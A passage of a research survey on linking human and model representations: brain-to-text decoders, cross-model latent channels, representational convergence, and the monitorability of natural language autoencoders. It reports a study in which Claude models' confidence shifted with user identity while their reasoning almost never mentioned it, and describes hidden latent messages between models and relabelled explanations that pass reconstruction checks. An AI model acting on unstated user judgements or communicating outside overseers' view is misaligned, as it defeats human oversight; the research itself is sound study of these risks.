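A model's written reasoning seldom reveals the influence of these guesses, though reading it would be simpler. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude models the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 people, some real and some invented, through the coding tool Claude Code. The tool normally puts the email address of a user's account into the model's context, so users reveal it without typing it. The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it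 would act as it had said it would, though for one researcher the drop was 5 points. In the main experiments, the models' reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials, so a person who checked only the reasoning would have missed nearly all of these effects.

Huang and colleagues have designed but not yet built Latent Mirror, an extension of TalkTuner that would draw on months or years of conversations. Users could ask which habits the system attributes to them, trace a judgement to past conversations and internal features, and change it.

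### Estimating concepts from choices

Similarity judgements give evidence about how people themselves organise concepts, whereas a profile sorts people into categories that a researcher has chosen. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well, which implies that the other two are more alike. Researchers can use thousands of these choices to estimate a space in which similar things lie close together.

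A neural network can do the same task. Software compares its vectors for the three pictures, finds the most similar pair and counts the remaining picture as the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compares networks with people in this way, using THINGS, a large collection of object pictures. People often disagree, for example about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart and colleagues, who gathered the judgements, used 25 responses for each of 1,000 triplets to estimate that no model could match more than about 67% of people's choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

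Muttenthaler and colleagues, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), use such choices to adjust a network's representations. They learn an affine transformation of the network's vectors, so that similarities between the transformed vectors predict what people choose. The predicted probability that a and b are the most similar pair among i, j and k is

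q(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

where S is the similarity between two transformed vectors. Suppose the similarity is 2 for knife and table and 1 for each of the other pairs. The formula then gives a probability of 0.58 that the candelabra is the odd one out, and 0.21 for each of the other two objects.

The simplest training method raises the probability of whatever answer people gave. If 40% of people choose the candelabra, 35% the knife and 25% the table, a method that learns only the most common answer would push the network's probability for the candelabra from 0.58 towards 1. Muttenthaler and colleagues also build people's uncertainty into the transformation, which would pull that probability down towards 0.40. The network would then represent the three objects as a hard case, as people do.

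This method uses patterns of choices, usually pooled from many people. It can bring a model closer to concepts that people share, but it captures little of what one person means by a word. It also doesn't show why people chose as they did. Someone who groups the knife with the candelabra may be thinking of metal or of a formal dinner.

### From brain activity to a language model's features

Recordings of the brain give more direct evidence, but a decoder has to translate them into words. Language models help because their activations have something in common with brain activity. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* describes an alignment between the two when a model and a person process the same text. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* extends this to vision. When people looked at photographs, a linear map from a language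 model's embeddings of the captions could predict activity across large parts of the visual system.

A decoder can use the same relationship in reverse. In its linear form it computes

ẑ = Wr + c

where r is the recorded brain activity, ẑ is an estimate of the features a language model would compute for a matching text, and W and c are numbers learned from examples. An early version appears in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*. The researchers trained it on brain scans of people thinking about single concepts, and it could then recover the approximate meaning of sentences, represented as the average of the vectors for their main words.

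In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) turned such features into full descriptions. He recorded people's brain activity while they watched videos, and trained linear decoders to predict from that activity a language model's features for the videos' captions. To describe a new recording, software repeatedly changes words in a candidate description and keeps the versions whose features are closer to the decoded ones. This is much like activation inversion, except that nobody can run the final description through the person's brain to check whether it produces the same activity.

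The descriptions captured what people had watched even when the method did not use the brain's language network, so the method seems to decode the content of a scene and not only words that people say to themselves. It also worked when people recalled videos from memory, which is closer to reading what a person has in mind than decoding what is on a screen.

### Recovering the gist of a story

The best-known decoder of continuous language was described by Tang and colleagues in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023). It uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. fMRI locates brain activity well but is slow. According to *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024), every word in a window of several seconds affects each image, so fMRI can't isolate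 single words.

Tang and colleagues therefore tried to decode meaning. A language model generated possible word sequences, and the decoder favoured those whose meaning fitted the recording. It recovered the gist of stories people heard or imagined telling, and of silent videos they watched. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the study had only three participants, each of whom had to listen to 16 hours of stories in a scanner, and that the results were not always accurate.

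Gist is hard to score. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of words you would have to replace, add or delete to get the correct sentence, divided by the number of words in that sentence. A good paraphrase can get nearly every word wrong. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore warns against pooling results from systems that pick a word from a list, recover a meaning or transcribe exact wording, even though all of them produce text.

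### Typing without surgery

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the skull, with a resolution of milliseconds, which is fast enough to decode exact wording. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) introduced Brain2Qwerty, a decoder from Meta. Thirty-five healthy volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them without seeing what they typed. One network processed half-second windows of brain signal, a second combined its outputs across the sentence, and a language model corrected the text. With MEG, the decoder got 32% of characters wrong on average and 19% for the best participants. With electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp and is much cheaper, it got 67% wrong on average.

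Decoders of this kind can do better than chance by using the timing of words instead of brain activity. If software cuts the recording at the start of each word, the gaps alone reveal roughly how long the words are. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports that word decoders still did clearly better than chance when researchers replaced the brain signals with synthetic ones that kept only the timing. In the same test, Brain2Qwerty's accuracy, weighted so that every character counts equally, fell from 35% to 7%, close to the 3% expected from guessing. Its results therefore do depend on brain activity.

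For the second version, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The new decoder no longer needs the timing of each keystroke. According to *Text Without Typing*, an encoder estimates the characters, a second network converts them into word embeddings, and a fine-tuned Qwen3 language model writes the sentence. The average word error rate was 39%. *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, published by The Decoder, reports a rate of 22% for the best participant, with at most one wrong word in 47% of that person's sentences.

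| Decoder | Characters wrong | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 28% | 55% |
| Encoder with letter statistics, as in the first version | 26% | 43% |
| Full second version with Qwen3 | 31% | 39% |

The language model gets more words right but more characters wrong, because it produces fluent sentences even when the signal is poor. A reader is less likely to notice these errors than garbled letters. For the participant with the worst results, the model turned "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs".

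Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each equal gain requires multiplying the hours of recording. The system does not yet work in real time. It also relies mainly on activity in the motor cortex, which controls the fingers, so it reads something narrower than a thought. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026) objects that there is currently no clear path from decoding typing to helping patients who can't move their fingers.

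### Heard, imagined and attempted speech

Speech is harder to decode without surgery. Decoders that don't require surgery have only recently achieved word error rates significantly better than chance, according to *The 2026 PNPL Competition*. Many researchers still work on a much easier task. The benchmark that *MEG2text* (2026) uses draws on more than 100 hours of recordings of people listening to speech. The decoder is given the time at which a word begins and has to rank fifty candidates, but neither a start time nor a list of candidates is available for a person's spontaneous thoughts.

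When the signal is weak, the language model has to supply more of the answer. A simple way to combine the two sources is

score(w) = log p_brain(w) + λ log p_LM(w)

where p_brain is the probability of word w given the recording, p_LM is its probability given the preceding words, and λ sets the influence of the language model. Suppose the recording favours "no" over "now" by 0.7 to 0.3, while the language model favours "now" by 0.8 to 0.2. With λ = 0.5 the decoder writes "no", and with λ = 1 it writes "now".

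In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) compared recordings of people hearing speech and imagining it. For imagined speech, decoding worked best when the language model was given more weight, and the model improved the results more than it did for heard speech. The researchers see this as a reason to use language models for people who can't speak. But it also means that the output for imagined speech, the most private kind, depends most on the language model's predictions, so a fluent transcript of someone's inner speech would be weak evidence of what they were thinking.

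Electrodes implanted in the brain require surgery but give a much clearer signal. Yang and colleagues report a word error rate of 5.10% on a shared benchmark of attempted speech, in which a person with paralysis tries to say a sentence. For typing with implants, The Decoder reports a rate below 2%. Yang and colleagues stress that lasting use also depends on recalibration, feedback and the user's control over the output. These systems decode deliberate attempts to communicate rather than private thoughts.

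### Writing to the brain with sentences

A model doesn't need an implant to influence a person's brain, since every sentence that someone reads changes their brain activity. What a model can add is a prediction of the effect. In outline, researchers record people's responses to many sentences and fit a function

predicted response = w · e(x)

where e(x) is a language model's representation of sentence x and w is a set of learned weights. They can then look for sentences with an especially high or low predicted response. If w is (2, −1), a sentence represented as (3, 1) has a predicted response of 5 and one represented as (1, 3) has a predicted response of −1.

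Tuckute and colleagues tested this approach on the brain's language network in a 2024 study. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain*, an interview with Martin Schrimpf, one of the researchers, reports that brain scans showed some sentences raising activity and others suppressing it, as the model had predicted. The magazine calls this the first non-invasive control of high-level brain activity in any field.

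"Control" here refers to how strongly the language network responds, which is far less specific than putting an idea into someone's head. Two sentences can produce the same amount of activity and mean different things, so the method is less specific than steering a language model, where a vector can represent a particular concept. Schrimpf says that researchers are still far from influencing activity in areas such as decision-making or general memory. He hopes that similar models will lead to a font that makes reading easier for people with dyslexia, or to better treatments for depression.

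### Refusal, correction and consent

The methods differ greatly in how much say a person has.

| Method | What the model receives | How a person can refuse | How a person can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile from text | Clues to personal traits | Leave out the clues, without knowing which ones matter | Change the guess, if the interface shows it |
| Odd-one-out choices | A pattern of choices | Not take part | Answer again, with little effect on pooled data |
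| fMRI or MEG | A neural signal | Stay out of the scanner or not cooperate | Reject the text, if they have another way to communicate |
| Implant | A neural signal from attempted speech or movement | Stop attempting | Reject or repeat the sentence |
| Designed sentences | Nothing | Stop reading | Not possible after reading |

Tang and colleagues tested whether a person could refuse to be decoded, and found that their decoder needed the person's cooperation both during the hours of training and during use. This is reassuring, but it covers only one decoder and three people. *The Autonomous Mind*, a paper on the right to freedom of thought, cautions against overstating what brain reading can do, but it also cites attempts to predict political views from the structure of the brain, which a person can't change by thinking about something else. Later decoders may also extract more from saved recordings,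 so consent to a scan should specify which analyses it allows and for how long.

Inference from text is the least direct of these methods but the hardest to refuse, because it needs no equipment and no cooperation beyond normal use. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how people feel about this. They built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who rated 215 of the inferences. The tool showed what a language model could infer, not what ChatGPT had encoded or stored.

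The participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. In 22 cases they disliked an inference that was wrong, and in 15 they disliked one that was right, for instance about unpublished research. A correction button would help only when the inference is wrong. When it is right, people need a way to delete it or restrict who can use it.

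Participants' comfort depended heavily on who used an inference about them. It averaged 3.75 when the AI platform used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside apps acted on it. A single agreement at sign-up can't capture these differences, so a system would need separate consent to draw an inference, keep it and pass it on. The participants had volunteered to have their chat histories analysed, and people who would refuse may be less comfortable with all three uses.

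People have to consent before they read a designed sentence, because it looks like any other text and takes effect as they read it. Schrimpf notes that no legal framework covers much of what researchers can already do with the brain, and that policymakers may not realise what is possible.

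## Connecting human and model representations directly

Most of the methods described so far turn a representation into words or categories before it reaches the other side. A shared latent channel would skip that step and link a person's internal representations directly to a model's activations. No one appears to have built one. It would need a map from signals recorded from the person to activations in the model, a map from activations back to something that changes the person's state, and a way for either side to detect and correct errors in both maps.

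The closest attempt covers part of the first map. In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) used existing MEG recordings to build an atlas of how the brain responds to individual words, then extracted axes from it. Small adapters converted the activations of TinyLlama, a small language model, into positions on these axes. The most reliable axis tracked how common a word is. Steering along it changed the frequency of the model's words more than steering along a direction learnt from text, and the output stayed more natural. Brain data can therefore supply a usable direction in a model, but word frequency is a very simple property, and nobody's brain was connected to the model while it ran.

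Maps between two networks work much better, because researchers can record and change every number on both sides.

### Linear maps and relative representations

Suppose model A represents "river" as (1, 0) and "money" as (0, 1), while model B represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The numbers differ, but A's space matches B's after a quarter turn. A researcher can find this turn from paired examples by choosing the matrix W that minimises

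Σᵢ ‖W aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' vectors for the same input. Here two pairs are enough, and the solution turns any (x, y) into (−y, x). It converts A's vector for "bank", (0.6, 0.8), into (−0.8, 0.6), although "bank" was not one of the pairs. A map learnt from some concepts therefore carries over to others, provided the two spaces have the same shape.

Merullo and colleagues connected image models to language models with a linear map, and Gupta and colleagues found that a rotation or reflection was enough to connect separately trained models of images and text. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), who describe these results in *Back into Plato's Cave*, warn that many such results come from restricted settings.

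Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map at all. They choose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₙ))

With "river" and "money" as anchors, "bank" becomes (0.6, 0.8) in both models, because turning a space does not change the angles within it.

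To test this, the researchers trained image autoencoders several times from different random starting points, then joined the first half of one to the second half of another. The average reconstruction error was 100.56 with ordinary representations and 8.16 with relative ones, compared with 2.78 when the halves were trained together. The method also worked across languages. Using translated reviews as anchors, a classifier trained on English product reviews scored 83 out of 100 on Spanish reviews and 66 on Japanese ones. With ordinary representations it scored 44 and 49, about as good as guessing.

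A person could also supply similarities without any brain recording, by making odd-one-out choices. Comparisons with a set of anchor pictures could in principle place a person's concept and a model's concept in the same coordinates. This would be slow, because the person would have to compare each new thing with many anchors (Moschella and colleagues used 300 for words). It would also work only if the person and the model arranged things at similar angles.

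### Translation without paired examples

Both methods require someone to know which items correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this requirement for embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, usually for search. Their method, vec2vec, learns from a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different texts. It converts both sets into a shared space and back, and its training rewards four things:

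- A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail to do so.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come back unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should end up close to where it started.
- Vectors that are similar before translation should still be similar afterwards.

The researchers translated a vector from one model and looked for the closest match among 8,192 genuine vectors from the other. The closest match was correct in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs were easy because models built on the same base network were compatible without translation. For Granite and GTR, which have different bases, translation raised the rate from 0% to 99%.

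The results were weaker on data unlike the training data. On medical records, the success rate ranged from 1% to 100%. The rate was at most 35% when the target was CLIP, a model trained on both images and text. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the two models, the method found almost no correct matches, but with 50,000 it found 81% of them.

Jha and colleagues expect this kind of translation to work for networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. A brain and a language model share neither, so vec2vec is only weak evidence that anyone could translate between them. If someone could, the privacy risk would be serious. The researchers used only translated vectors to extract some information about the contents of up to 80% of a set of emails. A similar method for brain recordings might not need the hours of cooperative training that current decoders require.

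### Channels between language models

Language models that work together usually exchange text. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, let one model, the Sharer, pass its internal state to another, the Receiver. The state they use is the key-value cache, the stored results that a transformer's attention looks up when it needs information from earlier tokens. Both models read the question, and a third network, the fuser, combines their caches at each layer n:

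new cacheₙ = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ)

Here Cₙ is the Receiver's cache, Sₙ is the Sharer's cache at a matching layer, and Fₙ is the fuser's output. A learned switch turns this addition on or off for each layer. During training, both language models stay frozen, and only the fuser changes.

With a Receiver of 0.6 billion parameters and a Sharer of 0.5 billion, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was as follows:

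| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver fine-tuned, no Sharer | 41.5% |
| Sharer writes an analysis for the Receiver | 42.6% |
| Fused caches, with a copy of the Receiver as Sharer | 46.4% |
| Fused caches, with a different model as Sharer | 48.0% |

Fusing caches was also faster than exchanging text, at about 0.4 seconds per question instead of 1.6 on one of the tests, because the Sharer didn't have to write anything. But the comparison favors fusion, since the fuser had been trained for its task and the text exchange had not. A more serious problem is that, as the fourth row shows, the Receiver gained 9.5 points from a copy of itself, which has no information the Receiver lacks, and only another 1.5 from a different model. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from extra processing by the fuser rather than from anything the other model communicated.

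Replacing a message with the wrong one is a better test of whether its content matters. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave each of two models one of the two facts needed to answer a question. A diffusion language model revises a whole draft repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. One model compressed its internal state into four vectors and sent them to the other. Accuracy was 80.8% when the receiver got the right vectors and 46.8% when it got vectors from another question, so the benefit depended on what the message contained.

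Some channels need no training. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes an orthogonal map directly and uses it to convert the sender's last-layer activations into inputs for the receiver. It was best or tied for best in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such channels, passing activations works only between models of similar design. This is discouraging for a link between a transformer and a brain.

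### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis offers one reason to expect compatible representations. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whatever kind of data they learnt from. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to people by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of the same reality. On this view, a map between a brain and a model would connect two representations of that reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to.

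Much of the evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Researchers give an image model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each item, they list the k most similar items according to each model and compute

score = (number of items on both lists) / k

If k is 10 and three items appear on both lists, the score is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that better language models had higher scores when compared with image models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia.

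Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with far larger collections. With k at 10, the average score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour for a picture of a car because there is only one other car. In a large one, the image model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Pairs of image models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a flaw in the measure can't fully explain the drop. When k grew with the collection, to 1% of all items, agreement between images and text stayed stable. So the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to about 100 to 250 words.

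Researchers also disagree about whether models converge as they improve. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that unrelated wide networks can look similar, and that choosing the best match among many layers inflates the scores further. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After this correction, the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore argue that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse measure.

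Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the correction can remove a real trend, so overall convergence remains possible. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent language models on reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found instead that it continues if the captions are clean and informative, though agreement between images and text remained well below agreement within either one. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) argues that conclusions about convergence depend as much on how researchers measure it as on the models.

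Convergence among language models may also be limited. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that it occurs mainly in the early processing of the input. Untrained networks were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), though these scores may partly reflect the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe.

On this evidence, a channel between a person and a model could probably convey that something is a car. It is much less certain that the channel could convey the finer distinctions that are hard to put into words, which are the main reason to want one.

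### Coordinates are not unique

A map has to be learnt because the numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning. Let h be an activation and W the weights that read it, so the output is Wh. Now rotate the activation with a matrix R, and undo the rotation in the weights:

h′ = Rh, W′ = WRᵀ, so W′h′ = WRᵀRh = Wh

Rᵀ reverses the rotation, so R and Rᵀ cancel out. For example, if h = (3, 4) and W = (2, 1), the output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. After a quarter turn, h′ = (−4, 3) and W′ = (−1, 2), and the output is still (−1) × (−4) + 2 × 3 = 10.

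The same thing works for a transformer's whole residual stream, with an adjustment to the rescaling step. Someone can rotate everything the layers add to the stream and undo the rotation wherever they read from it. The new model gives the same output as the old one for every input, but its activations look completely different. A decoder built for the old activations would fail on it. (Rotation does change the outputs if someone applies it inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately.)

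In practice, training slightly favours some coordinates. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each number in one model's activations to the most similar number in another's and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 for the original activations and 0.25 after a random rotation. In two experiments with brain scans of people reading sentences, the same method gave correlations of 0.065 and 0.071, which rotation reduced to 0.054 and 0.052. The effect appeared in all 12 models but is far too small to replace a learned map. With enough paired examples, a linear map can correct for any rotation, so mismatched coordinates are the easiest of the obstacles to overcome.

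### Many features share the same dimensions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0), and a simple probe for either of the others returns −1 instead of 0. Because of this overlap, small errors in a map between two such spaces can add or remove features unintentionally. Holmov and colleagues encountered a similar problem with user profiles, where editing one trait often changed others.

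Something similar happens in brains. De Varda and colleagues cite recordings from the frontal lobes of macaques in which many neurons responded to several aspects of a task at once. The responses also changed with context, so a fixed map might work during one task and fail during the next.

### Paired data are scarce and go out of date

To fit a map from a person to a model, researchers need recordings of the person's brain and the model's activations for the same inputs. The scans in de Varda and colleagues' study cover ten people and 627 sentences, with at most a few repetitions of each sentence per person. Suppose a map uses 1,000 brain measurements to predict each number in an activation. Even without noise, determining the map requires at least 1,000 independent examples. With only 627, infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly but give different predictions for new sentences. Researchers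 can favour simpler maps, but they can't recover information that the examples don't contain.

Collecting more data takes a long time. In those experiments, each sentence took about eight seconds, including a pause. Vec2vec needed about 50,000 vectors from one of its models. At eight seconds each, presenting that many sentences once would take 111 hours in a scanner.

Data from one person also do not transfer directly to another. de Varda and colleagues had to locate the language network separately in each participant. Even for one person, a map goes out of date as sensors move, the person learns, and developers update the model. Anchors might make recalibration easier, since the person would only have to repeat a fixed set of inputs, but someone would still have to check that the person's understanding of the anchors had not changed.

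### Training cannot send gradients through a person

The fuser in Cache-to-Cache learns from the Receiver's mistakes. If L is the error, y the Receiver's response, m the message and θ the fuser's settings, the change needed is

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂m · ∂m/∂θ

The middle term describes how the response would change if the message changed slightly. Software can calculate it for a language model because all the model's weights are available, but nobody can calculate it for a person.

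Researchers could estimate it by trial and error, but changing each number in a 100-number message in turn would take 100 trials per training step. Reinforcement learning, which trains the verbaliser in an NLA, needs only a score for each attempt, but usually needs many attempts. Fu and colleagues trained their fuser on 500,000 examples. A person who took ten seconds to respond to each would need almost 1,400 hours.

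A model that predicts a person's responses could stand in for the person during most of the training, as in the work on designing sentences to raise or suppress brain activity, but that model's errors would then carry over to the channel. Alternatively, the code could stay fixed while the person learns it, as people learn to read or type. This would probably work best for codes that resemble something people can already perceive.

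### Concepts with no counterpart

A map between human and model representations can only connect concepts that exist in both. Many concepts found in only one would have nothing to map to.

In the earlier example, suppose model A has a third dimension for a concept that B lacks, and none of the paired examples use it. The simplest map ignores that dimension, so it sends both (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 2) to (−0.8, 0.6), B's representation of "bank". B receives an ordinary concept with no sign that anything is missing, and a person in B's place might conclude that they had understood.

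Even related language models may encode context differently. Fu and colleagues inferred this about two models after mapping the cache of one, with 4 billion parameters, into the space of a much smaller one and finding that the result covered only part of that space. Koepke and colleagues compare models of images and text to animals that live in different perceptual worlds, such as a tick that senses warmth and a bat that hears echoes.

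A direct channel might provide better examples or faster feedback, but the person would still have to learn the new concept, as the chess grandmasters tried to do with AlphaZero's concepts.

### How much information could pass through

The usual argument for a direct channel is that words are too narrow. A residual-stream vector with 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

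A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). By this count, one vector holds as much information as about 3,900 tokens.

People are slow in comparison. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that they averaged the rates for activities such as typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. A fast typist presses about ten keys a second, and each letter of English adds only about one bit because readers can often guess the next one. They estimated the sensory rate by multiplying the 6 million cone cells in one eye by about 270 bits per second each.

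Other measurements give similar rates for people and lower rates for interfaces. The figures for speech and for brain interfaces in general come from *Signal Generation, Acquisition, and Processing in Brain Machine Interfaces*, a 2021 review that predates the best speech implants. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a non-surgical interface for moving a pointer.

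| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Human senses | about 1,000,000,000 |
| Human behaviour, overall estimate | about 10 |
| Slow speech | 7 to 15 |
| Computer mouse | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| Commercial brain implants, 2021 | below 3 |
| EEG interfaces, 2021 | up to 0.5 |
| Brainfingers | 0.3 to 0.5 |

At 10 bits per second, a person would need almost two hours to convey the raw contents of a single vector, but only a small fraction of those bits is useful information. Much of the precision in each number makes no difference to the output, and the numbers are not independent. An activation also can't contain more information about the input than the input itself does. A 100-token prompt contains at most 1,700 bits, and far less if it is ordinary English, because ordinary English is predictable.

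The part of an activation that the model can put into words may be smaller still. Gurnee and colleagues described this part with at most about 25 concepts. Choosing 25 concepts from a list of 100,000 takes about 330 bits, plus some for the strength of each. At the human rate, that takes about 33 seconds rather than hours.

The estimate of 10 bits per second has also drawn objections. It counts the choices that show up in a person's behaviour, so it may miss most of what they perceive or think. It also depends on which differences are counted. A measure based on words, for example, ignores differences in tone, timing and expression between two people who say the same sentence. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant company Paradromics, Angle puts the limit somewhat higher, at less than 50 bits per second across a range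 of tasks. The company has an interest in the answer, but even at its figure, people would be about a thousand times too slow to send a raw vector each second.

Older work supports a stable limit, at least in simple tasks. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes Hick's 1952 finding that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, which implies a constant information rate. Fitts later found a roughly constant rate for reaching movements.

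A slow channel can still be useful if both sides already share a lot. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 prepared options, and each option could stand for a complicated concept. A new word works this way, since it takes one token to use however long it took to learn. For many purposes, a larger shared vocabulary may help more than a faster channel.

### What perfect sensors would not solve

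If a device could record every neuron without noise and set the activity of each one, most of the difficulties with data would become engineering problems. Each example would provide far more information, and software could track drift as it happened. Researchers could also fit maps between different people's coordinates much more easily, although someone would still have to go through the examples.

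Overlapping features would remain a problem even with perfect recordings of a person's brain. Researchers can already read every activation in an open language model exactly, and they still can't separate all of its features. Perfect recordings wouldn't supply gradients either, because they show only how the person responded to one message. Predicting how the person would have responded to a slightly different message would take an accurate working model of their brain.

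If the limit on human throughput comes from the brain rather than the muscles, better sensors would not remove it. *Thinking slowly*, Caltech's account of Zheng and Meister's study, draws this conclusion and suggests that people would communicate through a neural interface at the same 10 bits per second. If the critics are right that behaviour reveals only part of what people think, an implant might do better.

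Better sensors wouldn't solve the problem of concepts that only the person or only the model has, since even a perfect recording of someone's brain doesn't contain a concept they lack. The device could try to write the concept into the person's brain, but errors would then be harder to correct. People can question a sentence because they know it came from someone else, but they might not be able to tell an implanted idea from one of their own.

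## Testing whether both sides mean the same thing

Two sides can exchange messages reliably and still take them to mean different things. NLAs carry this risk because researchers usually score them by how well the reconstructor rebuilds an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no such score can guarantee that a person will understand the text correctly.

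### What happens when two words change places

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for "river" and the second for "money". For the activation (4, 3), the verbaliser writes "river", and the reconstructor turns that word into (1, 0). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.8. Now suppose we change both halves of the NLA, so that the verbaliser swaps "river" and "money" in everything it writes and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the activation.

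| | Text a person reads | Reconstruction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original NLA | "river" | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| NLA with swapped words | "money" | (1, 0) | 0.8 |

The score is the same, but the second text misleads anyone who reads it. This holds for any one-to-one relabelling σ of all possible texts. If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. The relabelling and its reverse cancel out, much like a rotation of the residual stream and the matching change to the weights. A reconstruction score depends only on the vector that goes in and the vector that comes out, so it can't distinguish the two NLAs. What a person learns from the text depends on whether the NLA uses words as that person does.

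The proof doesn't show that real NLAs swap words. Their warm start and the penalty for drifting from its style make swapping less likely. Denamganaï also accepts that better reconstruction may go along with clearer text among the NLAs people train, but researchers would need separate evidence for that.

### Meaning as a convention

The philosopher David Lewis studied the same problem through signalling games. One player sees the situation and sends a signal. The other sees only the signal and acts, and both win if the action fits the situation. Suppose a lookout shows a red lamp for a flood and a green one for safety, and the villagers respond correctly every time. They would do just as well if both sides reversed the colours, but a visitor who assumed the opposite convention would be wrong every time. For Lewis, a signal's meaning is only the convention the players settle on.

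The verbaliser and the reconstructor develop their convention together, without the person who later reads the text. The reconstructor has to rebuild one activation, but a person checking a model has to decide which of several possible accounts is true, and training does not teach the verbaliser to rule out the false ones.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, dealt with pairs of AI agents that had learnt to cooperate by sending each other vectors. Nobody speaks both English and "neuralese", so the researchers had no translated examples to learn from. Instead, they counted a vector and an English phrase as equivalent if both lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They measured the difference as

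D = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x) / p′(x))

where p(x) is the probability the listener gives to situation x after the original message, and p′(x) is the probability after the translation. D is 0 when the beliefs match. The researchers averaged D over the situations in which speakers use the message, and chose the phrase with the lowest average.

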